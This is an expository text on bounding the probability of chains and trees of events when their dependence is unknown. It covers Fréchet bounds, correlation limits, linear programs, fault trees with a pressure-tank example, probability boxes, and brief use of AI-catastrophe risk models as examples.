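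Suppose the experiment shows that 60% of customers would buy with a discount and 70% would decline at full price. In the sales records, half the customers received the discount, and 90% of them bought. The other half faced the full price, and 50% of them declined. To match the experiment's overall shares, 30% of the full-price group must have been willing to buy with a discount, and 90% of the discount group must have been unwilling to buy at full price. If we treat the two groups as scenarios, the share of customers with both responses is between 0.8 and 0.9 in the discount group and between 0 and 0.3 in the full-price group. Averaging these bounds gives 0.4 to 0.6 for all customers, whereas the experiment alone gives 0.3 to 0.6.

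With two groups, the overall probability and the probability in one group determine the probability in the other. This no longer holds with three or more groups, and the scenario formula doesn't apply directly. Shu and Li prove sharp bounds for any number of groups.

### Probabilities of pairs

An analyst may have records of how often two steps happened together. Suppose three steps have marginal probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The marginals alone put the probability that all three happen between 0.1 and 0.6.

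Now suppose records show that the first two steps happen together with probability 0.65. Treating this pair as a single event and combining it with the third step gives a lower bound of 0.65 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.25. The upper bound is still 0.6, because the third step is less likely than the pair.

Next suppose that the second and third steps happen together with probability 0.55. Both pairs include the second step, so both fit inside an event of probability 0.7. Since 0.65 and 0.55 add up to 1.2, they must overlap by at least 0.5, and where they overlap all three steps happen. The conjunction cannot be more likely than either pair, so it lies between 0.5 and 0.55. In general, writing P₁₂ and P₂₃ for the probabilities of the two pairs,

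max(0, P₁₂ + P₂₃ − p₂) ≤ P(all three happen) ≤ min(P₁₂, P₂₃).

Two facts about pairs of steps reduce the width of the interval from 0.5 to 0.05, without any information about how the first and third steps are related. The product of the marginals, 0.336, lies well outside the narrower interval.

For longer chains there is a simple rule that improves on adding up the doubts. Padmanabhan and Natarajan (2019), in *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables*, describe a bound that David Hunter and Keith Worsley found separately for the disjunction of several events. Applied to the failures of steps, it says

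P(all steps happen) ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts) + (sum of the probabilities that both steps of a chosen pair fail).

The chosen pairs must form a tree, meaning that if we draw each step as a dot and each chosen pair as a line between two dots, the lines connect all the dots without a loop. In the example the doubts are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9. The first two steps both fail with probability 1 − 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.65 = 0.15, and the last two both fail with probability 0.25. The lower bound is 1 − 0.9 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.5, as before.

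The rule works because the sum of the doubts counts each case once for every step that fails in it. If m steps fail, a tree has at most m − 1 lines among them, so subtracting one for each line still leaves the case counted at least once. Subtracting pairs that form a loop can remove too much. In the coin example, the doubts add up to 1.5 and each pair of events fails together with probability 1/4. Subtracting all three pairs' probabilities from that sum would give a "lower bound" of 0.25 for a conjunction that never occurs, whereas subtracting two gives the correct value, zero.

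Another mistake is to confuse the probability that two steps both happen with a conditional probability. If the first two steps happen together with probability 0.65, the probability of the second given the first is 0.65/0.8, or about 0.81. If an analyst asks an expert how likely the second step is once the first has happened, and enters the answer as the probability of both, the analysis will imply that both steps happen more often than the second step does by itself, which is impossible.

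Knowing a hypothesis's probability given each of two pieces of evidence separately may not narrow the bounds on its probability given both. R-universe's *Probability bounds of logical expressions*, the documentation of a program for calculating such bounds, gives an example based on a result that Hailperin proved in 2006. If a hypothesis has probability 0.7 given one piece of evidence and 0.8 given another, its probability given both can be anything from 0 to 1. Likewise, an estimator who has considered a step in a chain given each earlier step separately has not yet estimated the factor that the chain rule needs, which is the step's probability given all the earlier steps together.

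### Correlation between two steps

Statisticians often summarise dependence with a correlation coefficient. To apply one to events, we can score each event 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, and take the ordinary correlation of the scores. Ferson and colleagues attribute this approach to D. J. Lucas. If the events have probabilities a and b and the correlation is r, then

P(both happen) = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

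If two events have probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, the probability that both occur is 0.064, the product, when their correlation is zero, and 0.101 when it is 0.2. Together with their individual probabilities, the correlation between two events completely determines their joint distribution, whereas a correlation between two quantities leaves much of theirs open.

The typical mistake is to suppose that r can take any value from −1 to 1. Setting r to −1 in this example gives a probability of −0.124. The formula is correct, but no two events with these marginals can have that correlation. The conjunction has to stay within its Fréchet interval, so the correlation has to lie between

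If events A and B have probabilities a and b, both strictly between 0 and 1, the correlation between them must lie between (max(0, a + b − 1) − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)) and (min(a, b) − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

If two events have probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, the correlation between them can range from −0.339 to 0.831. For the permit and the loan, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the range is about −0.33 to 0.76, so an analyst can't use a correlation of 0.8 to represent "strong but not perfect" dependence between them. The upper limit is 1 only when the two events are equally likely, and the lower limit is −1 only when their probabilities add up to 1.

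An analyst who can give only a range for the correlation can use it to calculate a range for the probability that both events happen. If the correlation between getting the permit and getting the loan is between 0 and 0.3, the probability of getting both is between 0.56 and about 0.615.

A small positive correlation can make rare events much more likely to occur together. If the two safety valves described earlier fail independently, they fail together once in a million demands. With a correlation of 0.1, which many people would call weak, they fail together about once in ten thousand demands, a hundred times as often.

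Correlation can also be measured in more than one way. Ferson and colleagues describe a coefficient different from the one in the Lucas formula. It is based on a family of joint distributions introduced by M. J. Frank and can take any value from −1 to 1 for any pair of marginals. For events of probability 0.29 and 0.22, a coefficient of 0.2 on Frank's scale gives a conjunction of 0.0695, compared with 0.101 from the Lucas formula. If an expert says that two steps have "a correlation of about 0.2", we therefore can't calculate the probability of both without knowing which coefficient the expert means.

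### The general case as a linear program

Analysts rarely have only one of these kinds of information. They may have the marginal probabilities of three events, the joint probability of one pair, and a belief about the direction of another dependence. Hailperin's linear program, introduced in the previous section, can use all of this at once.

With three steps there are eight combinations, and the program has one unknown for each. Write x₁₂ for the probability that the first and second steps happen and the third does not, x₁ for the probability that only the first happens, x₀ for the probability that none does, and so on. For the example with marginals of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the program is:

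- Find the smallest and the largest possible value of x₁₂₃,
- subject to x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁₂ + x₁₃ + x₂₃ + x₁₂₃ = 1,
- x₁ + x₁₂ + x₁₃ + x₁₂₃ = 0.8 (the first step),
- x₂ + x₁₂ + x₂₃ + x₁₂₃ = 0.7 (the second step),
- x₃ + x₁₃ + x₂₃ + x₁₂₃ = 0.6 (the third step),
- and no unknown below zero.

The solutions are the Fréchet bounds, 0.1 and 0.6. Each further piece of knowledge adds a constraint. Knowing the probabilities of the two pairs adds x₁₂ + x₁₂₃ = 0.65 and x₂₃ + x₁₂₃ = 0.55, which changes the solutions to 0.5 and 0.55.

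Other kinds of knowledge fit the same form:

- A conditional probability becomes an equation once both sides are multiplied by the probability of the condition. For instance, "the third step has probability 0.9 given the first two" becomes x₁₂₃ = 0.9 × (x₁₂ + x₁₂₃).
- Positive dependence at the third step becomes an inequality, x₁₂₃ ≥ 0.6 × (x₁₂ + x₁₂₃).
- A claim that the first and third steps cannot happen without the second becomes x₁₃ = 0.
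- Two scenarios can enter as a further event that either happens or does not, which doubles the number of unknowns.

Some independence assumptions cannot be added to the linear program because they multiply two unknowns together, which makes the program nonlinear. Finding sharp bounds from pairwise probabilities is also computationally hard when there are many events.

A solver returns the joint distributions that produce the extreme values as well as the values themselves. One pair of solutions for the example is:

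| Steps that happen | Lowest conjunction | Highest conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| First and second only | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Second and third only | 0.05 | 0 |
| First and third only | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.05 |
| Third only | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |

These distributions show what an analyst would have to believe for each extreme to be true. In the distribution that gives the lower bound, the second step never happens alone. If the records contain cases in which it did, the analyst can add their probability to the program as a constraint, and the lower bound will rise by exactly that amount.

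The lower bound comes from adding the equations for the two pairs and subtracting the equation for the second step, which leaves x₁₂₃ − x₂ = 0.5. Since x₂ cannot be negative, x₁₂₃ is at least 0.5. Every bound from a linear program has a short proof of this kind, in which the inputs are multiplied by fixed numbers and added up. The multipliers (here +1 for each pair and −1 for the second step) also measure how sensitive the bound is to each input. If the estimate for the first pair falls by 0.01, the lower bound falls by 0.01, while a small change in the first step's marginal has no effect.

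The program that R-universe documents solves such problems from a list of stated probabilities. Its worked example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize behind it. The contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Under the standard assumptions, switching wins with probability exactly 2/3. One of these assumptions is that the host chooses at random between the other two doors when the contestant has picked the prize. Without it, the program returns an interval from 1/2 to 1, so switching is still never worse than staying, though the exact figure of 2/3 no longer follows. Analysts can test any assumption about dependence in this way, by removing it and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

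The same approach works for quantities such as costs. Iskandar cuts the distribution of each input into slices and treats the probability of each combination of slices as an unknown. These unknowns must add up to the total probability of each slice, and a linear program finds the smallest and largest possible results. In his example decision model, the dependence assumption materially changed the output bounds, and analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave narrower ranges of plausible outcomes.

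### When the inputs contradict each other

Sometimes the program has no solution, which means that the analyst's inputs are infeasible. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, call a set of probabilities feasible if some events have exactly those probabilities.

A careless assumption could cause this problem in the example above. Suppose the analyst has records for the first two pairs, 0.65 and 0.55, but none for the first and third steps, and assumes that those two are independent. Their joint probability would then be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. But the other inputs imply that all three steps happen together with probability at least 0.5, so the joint probability of the first and third must also be at least 0.5. Each of the three pair probabilities is possible on its own, but they cannot all be correct, and an analyst who multiplied or averaged them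 would get an answer with no warning of the inconsistency.

Such contradictions cannot arise when the pairs form a tree. Padmanabhan and Natarajan show that some joint distribution then fits all the pairs, provided each pair is possible on its own. One can be built by starting with any step and adding the others one at a time, with each depending directly only on the already added step it is paired with. In the example, this gives 0.65 × 0.55 / 0.7, or about 0.51, for all three steps. A contradiction can arise when a further pair closes a loop. Their example is the impossible case from the previous section, three mutually exclusive events that each have probability 1/2.

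The program's failure does not show which input is wrong. With a joint probability of 0.48 for the first and third steps, deleting any one of the three pairwise probabilities restores a solution. So does raising 0.48 to 0.50, lowering either of the other pairwise probabilities by 0.02, or raising the second step's marginal from 0.7 to 0.72. A second linear program can find the smallest adjustment that makes the inputs consistent, but the analyst still has to decide which estimate has the weakest support, which in this case is the one that came from assuming independence.

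Kaski and colleagues point out that feasibility is guaranteed when the probabilities come from existing data. Counts of how often each step and each pair occurred in one set of cases describe a joint distribution that exists. Infeasible inputs therefore usually come from different sources, such as several experts, separate data sets, or a mixture of records and guesses. A gap of 0.02 may be due to rounding or small samples, but a gap of 0.2 more likely means that the people who supplied the numbers had different events in mind. In that case, the analyst should settle the definitions before calculating any bounds.

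## Combining "and" and "or" steps in a tree

A chain of steps describes one way for an outcome to happen, but many outcomes can happen in several ways. A house may burn down because a wire overheats next to dry timber, or because someone leaves a pan on the stove and goes out. Each route is a conjunction of steps, and the fire is the disjunction of the routes. Engineers draw this structure as a fault tree, with the outcome, called the top event, at the top. Below it, "and" and "or" gates show how smaller events combine into larger ones. The branches end in basic events, whose probabilities the analyst must estimate from data or judgement.

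*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Models of AI catastrophe also have "and" and "or" gates. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Joseph Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold, with Nate Soares's, in which any of several conditions is enough, and calls both simplifications.

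Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree with both "and" and "or" steps. Six conditions at the top must all hold. One of them, that someone builds an AI able to improve itself repeatedly, is an "or" over several possible designs. One of those designs, a digital copy of a whole brain, is an "and" of scanning a brain, translating the scan and simulating the result. They assigned no probabilities because they thought many of the parameters were too uncertain.

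### Passing intervals up the tree

An analyst evaluates a tree from the bottom, one gate at a time, and feeds each result into the gate above. At each gate the analyst chooses what to assume about the dependence between the two inputs. If they have probabilities a and b, the choices are:

| Assumption at the gate | "And" gate | "Or" gate |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | ab | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) |
| Perfect dependence | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
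| Opposite dependence | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) |
| Positive dependence | ab to min(a, b) | max(a, b) to 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) |
| None | max(0, a + b − 1) to min(a, b) | max(a, b) to min(1, a + b) |

When a gate produces an interval, the gates above it must take intervals as inputs. This is simple because none of these formulas decreases when a or b increases. The analyst computes the lower end of the result from the lower ends of both inputs, and the upper end from their upper ends.

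The method requires one judgement about dependence per gate, far fewer than one per pair of events. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five parameters has ten pairs, and a model with ten parameters has forty-five. They also say that most current models of AI risk assume independent parameters, rarely with good grounds. Ferson and colleagues argue that the default at a gate should be to make no assumption about dependence, which is the last row of the table.

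### The pressure tank

Ferson and colleagues apply the method to a standard engineering example, a pump that compresses air into a tank. When the tank is full, a pressure switch (S) opens, which makes a relay (K2) cut the power to the motor. As a backup, a timer relay (R) shuts the system down through another relay (K1) after 60 seconds of continuous pumping. An operator starts the system with an on-switch (S1).

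The tank ruptures during pumping if the tank itself (T) fails at a pressure it should withstand, or if K2 fails, or if S fails and the backup shutdown fails with it. A failure of S1, K1 or R is enough to defeat the backup. As a formula, the top event is

T or (K2 or (S and (S1 or (K1 or R)))).

The estimated failures per 100,000 demands on the system are 0.5 for T, 3 each for K2, K1 and S1, and 10 each for S and R. The next table shows each step up the tree in the same units.

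| Gate | Independence | No assumption |
|---|---|---|
| K1 or R | 13 | 10 to 13 |
| S1 or the line above | 16 | 10 to 16 |
| S and the line above | 0.0016 | 0 to 10 |
| K2 or the line above | 3.0016 | 3 to 13 |
| T or the line above (rupture) | 3.5016 | 3 to 13.5 |

Ferson and colleagues round these results to 3.5 in 100,000 under independence and 3 to 14 in 100,000 with no assumption about dependence. The second result is sharp as well as valid because each basic event appears only once in the tree. The two sides of every gate therefore involve different events, and the dependence among events on one side does not restrict how that side can overlap with the other.

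In another case, the analyst has information about only some of the dependences. The analyst is confident that T is independent of everything else and that S1 is independent of K1 and R, and believes that K1 and R always fail together. The failures of S and of the backup have a correlation of 0.15 on Frank's scale. The analyst assumes nothing about how K2 relates to the events below it. The reported interval is 3.499 to 3.504 in 100,000, but the paper's own formulas give a lower upper end, about 3.5015 in 100,000.

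This interval is narrow because T and K2 can each cause a rupture alone, and they account for 3.5 of the total. Every other path to a rupture goes through the "and" gate at S. With a Frank correlation of 0.15, S and the backup fail together only about 12% more often than under independence, or roughly 1.5 times in 100 million demands. The unknown dependence of K2 therefore affects only its overlap with this very rare event.

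If the analyst drops the assumption at that one gate, the backup could fail every time S fails, and the interval becomes 3.5 to 13.5 in 100,000. If S and the backup are independent and the analyst assumes nothing at the other four gates, the interval is only 3.0 to 3.5 in 100,000. An engineer who has time to investigate only one dependence in this system should therefore check whether the pressure switch and the backup can fail together.

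The result also depends on what "0.15" means. If it is an ordinary correlation, S and the backup fail together about 1.7 times in 100,000 demands, over a thousand times as often as on Frank's scale, and the interval for a rupture becomes 3.5 to 5.2 in 100,000. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) used the ordinary correlation on the same tree, with a range for each failure rate. Its mixed case reached 6.6 in 100,000, while the 2004 report, using the same ranges and Frank's scale, had reached 4.1. The narrow mixed interval therefore results from choosing Frank's model, and an engineer would need evidence for that choice.

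### Several routes to one catastrophe

Suppose an analyst thinks a catastrophe could happen by any of three routes, with probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%. With no assumption about how the routes are related, the probability of catastrophe is between 5% and 10%. If the routes are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 9.7%, close to the top of the interval.

If a shared cause such as weak oversight makes every route more likely, the routes are positively dependent and the answer lies between 5% and 9.7%. But if each figure is the probability that its route is the one that actually causes the catastrophe, the routes are mutually exclusive and the total is exactly 10%.

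The routes in published lists are likely to overlap in this way. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps separate pathways for six risks, including cyberattacks, sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control. One poorly secured system could contribute to all three. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes two broad routes to existential catastrophe and acknowledges that they may interact.

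The interval of 5% to 10% takes the route probabilities as given, but each usually comes from a chain of steps. Suppose the three probabilities were calculated as 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25. If the steps may not be independent, the route probabilities could be as high as 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2, or as low as zero. The probability of catastrophe could then be anywhere from 0 to 65%. As with the tank, nearly all the width comes from the "and" gates. Assuming independence at those gates can give a figure that is far too low, while assuming independence between the routes gives one near the maximum, so the two errors need not cancel.

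If the list of routes is incomplete, the lower limit of 5% still holds, because catastrophe is at least as likely as its most likely route. The upper limit of 10%, however, may be too low. Barrett and Baum add an "other" branch at several points for this reason. If the analyst gives such a branch a probability of 4%, the interval becomes 5% to 14%.

Sometimes the analyst is not sure which gate belongs in the tree. Barrett and Baum mark some gates "AND/OR?" because researchers disagree on whether one failed safety measure would make an AI's goals unsafe or whether several would have to fail. If two measures fail with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, the probability of unsafe goals is between 0 and 0.3 with an "and" gate and between 0.4 and 0.7 with an "or" gate. These intervals do not overlap, so even knowing exactly how the two failures depend on each other would not make up for not knowing the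 gate.

### Events that appear in more than one branch

Routes to the same outcome often share a step. Suppose an outcome happens if A and B both happen, or if A and C both happen, and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If we work gate by gate and assume nothing about dependence, the probability of "A and B" is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the probability of "A and C" is between 0.2 and 0.5. The "or" gate then puts the probability of the outcome between 0.2 and 1.0.

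But the outcome cannot happen without A, so its probability cannot exceed 0.5. It can also be written as "A and (B or C)". "B or C" has a probability between 0.7 and 1.0, so the "and" gate gives 0.2 to 0.5. This interval is sharp because each event appears only once in the expression.

The wider interval is valid but not sharp. The rule for the final "or" gate allows for any overlap between its inputs, including the true one, so the interval must contain the true probability. But some of these overlaps are impossible. For the probability to reach 1.0, each route would have to happen half the time and the two could never happen together. A would then have to happen every time, but its probability is only 0.5. The calculation in effect uses that 0.5 twice, as if each route had its own A.

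Repeated events are a bigger problem for a calculation that assumes independence. If A, B and C are independent, the routes have probabilities 0.30 and 0.35, and treating the routes as independent gives 0.545, which is more than the probability of A. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) explains that the fast bottom-up calculation works only when no two gates share an event below them. For other cases it recommends a binary decision diagram, a chart that follows each basic event's two possible states and so counts a shared event once.

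Software can introduce repeated events into a fault tree that had none when it simplifies the tree by listing its minimal cut sets, a common method. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) defines these as the smallest sets of basic events that together cause the top event. The pressure tank's tree has five: T alone, K2 alone, and S paired with each of S1, K1 and R. S therefore appears three times. With no assumption about dependence, adding the upper limits for the five sets gives an upper limit of 19.5 ruptures in 100,000 demands, compared with 13.5 from the original tree.

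Not every formula can be rearranged to remove the repetition. The majority-vote system described earlier, with three sensors that each fail with probability 0.01, fails if A and B fail, or A and C, or B and C. Adding the upper bounds for the three pairs gives 0.03. Rewriting the formula as "(A and (B or C)) or (B and C)" lowers the total to 0.02, which is still above the sharp upper bound of 0.015. Since every version gives valid bounds, an analyst can calculate several and keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

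Unlike a repeated event, a shared cause may not be visible in the formula. In Barrett and Baum's tree, research review boards could affect both whether anyone builds a self-improving AI and whether its developers try to contain it. These are different events in different branches, but assuming that the branches are independent would still be wrong. Gate-by-gate bounds calculated without any assumption about dependence already allow for such a connection.

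### When sharp bounds are hard to compute

Ferson and colleagues warn that finding the sharpest possible bounds for an arbitrary formula is NP-hard. No known method solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) proves that it is hard to decide whether any joint distribution fits a given list of probabilities for "or" statements, even when each statement involves at most two events. Bounding a probability is at least as hard, since a complete answer would also show when no distribution fits.

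Their proof turns a known hard puzzle into a question about probabilities. The puzzle is to colour the points of a network red, green or blue so that no two linked points match. For each point, the proof defines three events, "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue", each with probability 1/3, and requires that no two of them happen together. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, exactly one colour always applies. The proof also requires that linked points never share a colour.

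If some joint distribution meets these conditions, any combination of events with positive probability is a solution to the puzzle. Conversely, cycling the colours in one solution gives two more, and assigning probability 1/3 to each of the three meets every condition. A general method for checking probabilities would therefore solve every colouring puzzle.

Real risk models are rarely so complicated. According to Ferson and colleagues, bounds that are valid but may not be sharp take only about 4n calculations for n inputs. When only a few events repeat, the analyst can often rearrange the formula, or split the calculation into cases according to whether each shared event happens. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) uses this split to combine fault trees that share events. Each shared event doubles the number of cases, so ten shared events give 1,024. The analyst also needs the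 probabilities of the other events in each case, which are easy to supply if the events are independent but may otherwise be unknown.

For formulas that are hard to rearrange, the linear program gives sharp bounds for up to about twenty events without special techniques. Larger problems are sometimes manageable because a solution can use few combinations of events. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that if any distribution fits m stated probabilities, then one fits that uses at most m + 1 combinations. With twenty marginals, this is 21 combinations out of more than a million, so a solver can search for useful combinations instead of listing them all. *Generalized probabilistic satisfiability through integer programming* (2015) presents a related algorithm that uses whole-number variables and handles more complicated statements about probabilities.

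The analyst may not need the sharpest bounds. If a regulator accepts up to 20 ruptures in 100,000 demands, the crude limit of 19.5 from the cut sets is enough to show that the pressure tank passes. If the regulator accepts only 15, the analyst needs the tighter limit of 13.5 from the original tree.

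## Steps whose probabilities are themselves uncertain

An engineer with years of failure records may be able to give each basic event in a fault tree a single probability. Forecasters of events with no track record usually have less evidence, and may say only that a step has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. They can still calculate bounds, but the bounds must allow for uncertainty about the steps' probabilities as well as about how the steps depend on each other.

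### Ranges in place of single numbers

Suppose the first of two steps has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the second has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. If the steps are independent, the chance that both happen is between 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If their dependence is unknown, the lowest probabilities give a lower bound of 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1, and the highest give an upper bound of 0.7, the smaller of 0.8 and 0.7.

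| Assumption about dependence | Steps at exactly 0.7 and 0.6 | Steps at 0.6–0.8 and 0.5–0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.42 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Positive dependence | 0.42 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| None | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.70 |

The same reasoning covers a chain of n steps. If step i has a probability between lᵢ and uᵢ, then

max(0, l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all of them happen) ≤ min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).

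These bounds are sharp if each probability can lie anywhere in its range regardless of the others. The lower bound depends on the lower ends of all the ranges, but the upper bound depends only on the smallest upper end. If further research showed that the first step had a probability of at least 0.7, the lower bound in the example would double to 0.2 and the upper bound would stay at 0.7.

Using the ends of the ranges works because a conjunction never becomes less likely when one of its steps becomes more likely. The same is true of any tree of "and" and "or" gates, but not, for example, of the chance that exactly one of two events happens. Ferson and colleagues show that for events with probabilities a and b, this chance lies between the difference of a and b and the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b. If b is 0.5 and a is between 0.4 and 0.6, both ends of a's range give 0.1 to 0.9, but a value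 of 0.5 for a gives 0 to 1. The remedy is to divide the range into smaller ranges, calculate bounds for each, and keep the lowest and highest results.

The interval can also be too wide if a formula contains the same probability several times, as with trees that have repeated events. Ferson and colleagues take two events with a correlation of 0.2 and probabilities of 4.5–5.5% and 0.5–1.5%. Evaluating the Lucas formula term by term gives a 0.312–0.642% chance that both occur, and dividing each input range into ten parts narrows this to 0.315–0.637%. The choice of dependence matters far more, since assuming independence gives 0.02–0.08% and making no assumption about dependence gives 0–1.5%.

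Saying that a quantity lies in a range is a weaker claim than saying it is uniformly distributed over that range. Ferson and Siegrist, in *Verified computation with probabilities*, describe a question posed on a mailing list for risk analysts: if A is between 2 and 4, and B is between 3 and 5, what can we say about A + B? Half the respondents treated all the values in each range as equally likely and simulated the sum, which gives a triangular distribution that peaks at 7 and has more than two-thirds of its probability between 6.1 and 7.9. The other half answered only that the sum is between 5 and 9.

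Ferson and Siegrist think the second answer is correct, because nothing in the question makes 7 more likely than 5. Many probabilists disagree. The statistician Dennis Lindley, for example, held that probability is the only sound way to think about uncertainty, so an analyst with little evidence should still settle on one distribution. The dispute is about whether a rational person must always be able to say which of two events is more probable, or that they are equally probable. Someone who thinks so can still use the interval as a sensitivity analysis, since it contains the result of every distribution the analyst might have chosen.

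### Probability boxes

Analysts often know more about a quantity than its range but less than its full distribution. They can represent this knowledge with a probability box, or p-box, a lower and an upper distribution function that enclose the unknown one. For any value x, the two curves give the lowest and highest probability that the quantity is at most x. If the curves coincide, the p-box is an ordinary distribution.

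A range and a median are enough to build a p-box. Iskandar does this for the probability that an imported animal has a disease, using a range of 0.0002 to 0.0032 and a median of 0.0016. Half of the distribution lies on each side of the median, but each half can be anywhere within its side. The upper curve of the p-box has the two halves at their lowest possible values, 0.0002 and 0.0016, and the lower curve has them at their highest, 0.0016 and 0.0032.

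A mean works differently, because a very high value in some cases requires low values in others. Iskandar's second input is the cost of an outbreak, which lies between 5 and 20 million with a mean of 10 million. How likely could a cost of 15 million or more be? The probability is highest if every other case costs the minimum. Half the cases at 15 and half at 5 average 10, so the answer is one half. In general, if the quantity has minimum m, maximum M and mean μ, its distribution function F satisfies

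F(x) ≤ (M − μ)/(M − x) for x below the mean, and F(x) ≥ (x − μ)/(x − m) for x above it.

Below the mean the lower limit is 0, and above it the upper limit is 1.

*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) reviews many other sources of p-boxes, including measurements with known error, small samples, and qualitative facts such as a distribution being symmetric. It also covers ways to combine several estimates of the same quantity. An analyst who trusts every estimate can keep only the distributions that all of them allow, while one who believes only that at least one is correct can use a p-box that encloses them all.

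The two curves can lose some of what the analyst knew. In the outbreak example, a cost that followed the lower curve would have a mean of about 15.5 million, and one that followed the upper curve would have a mean of about 5.9 million, but the stated mean is 10 million. Ferson and Siegrist therefore allow a p-box to include separate limits on the mean, variance and shape, which software can use in later calculations.

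A p-box also differs from a distribution over distributions, which analysts call second-order probability. Suppose one cost model gives a project a 0.2 chance of exceeding its budget and another gives it a 0.6 chance. An analyst using second-order probability assigns a weight to each model, and equal weights give a chance of 0.4. A p-box assigns no weights, so the chance stays between 0.2 and 0.6. The single figure is more useful if the analyst has evidence for the weights, but without that evidence it is a compromise that neither model supports.

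For a single step, the overall probability is the mean of the uncertain probability. Suppose a forecaster says that a step's probability is between 0.2 and 0.8 and is equally likely to be above or below 0.5. The mean is lowest if half the weight is at 0.2 and half at 0.5, and highest if half is at 0.5 and half at 0.8. The step's overall probability is therefore between 0.35 and 0.65, so knowing the median halves the width of the original range. With several steps, the mean of the product also depends on whether the errors in the estimates tend to go in the same direction.

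### Adding two quantities whose dependence is unknown

Suppose two building tasks follow one another, and the builder knows the distribution of each task's duration but not how the two are related. How likely is the pair to finish within a given time? Ferson and colleagues trace the general question to the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, and credit Makarov with solving it in 1981. If the durations X and Y have distribution functions F and G, then for any deadline z,

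max(0, F(x) + G(y) − 1) ≤ P(X + Y ≤ z) ≤ min(1, F(x) + G(y))

for every pair of numbers x and y that add up to z. The best lower bound is the largest value of the left side over all such pairs, and the best upper bound is the smallest value of the right side.

Both sides are Fréchet bounds on two events. If the first task takes at most x and the second takes at most y, the total is at most z. The chance of meeting the deadline is therefore at least the chance that both events happen, which is at least F(x) + G(y) − 1. Conversely, if the total is at most z, then the first task takes at most x or the second takes at most y, because otherwise the total would exceed z. The chance of meeting the deadline is therefore at most the chance that at least one of the events happens, which is at most F(x) + G(y).

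Now suppose each task is equally likely to take one, two, three or four weeks. For a deadline of four weeks, every split gives a lower bound of 0. For the upper bound, the split can fall between whole weeks. If the first task takes more than 1.5 weeks and the second more than 2.5, they take at least two and three weeks, or five in total, and miss the deadline. The chance of meeting it is therefore at most F(1.5) + G(2.5) = 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

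| Both tasks finished within | Lowest | Opposite dependence | Independence | Perfect dependence | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 weeks | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6 weeks | 0.50 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 7 weeks | 0.75 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8 weeks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

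The chance of finishing within four weeks reaches 0.75 if first tasks of one, two, three and four weeks are always paired with second tasks of three, two, one and four weeks, respectively. The totals are then 4, 4, 4 and 8 weeks. Each entry in the "lowest" and "highest" columns is sharp, meaning that some pairing attains it, but no single pairing attains a whole column. With the pairing above, for example, the work never finishes within three weeks, although with another pairing it does so half the time.

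Knowing the direction of the dependence narrows the bounds. If the two durations are at least as likely to both be short, and to both be long, as they would be if they were independent, Ferson and colleagues replace F(x) + G(y) − 1 with F(x) × G(y), and F(x) + G(y) with 1 − (1 − F(x))(1 − G(y)). The chance of finishing within four weeks is then between 0.25 and 0.625. The upper bound for two weeks stays at 0.25, which is consistent with Ferson and colleagues' finding that knowing the direction helps least with extreme outcomes.

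The builder might instead know only that the second task takes between one and four weeks. The chance of finishing within four weeks is then at most 0.75, the chance that the first task takes three weeks or less, and it could be 0. Every row has the same lowest and highest values as before, so knowing that the second task's four durations are equally likely does not tighten these bounds while the dependence is unknown.

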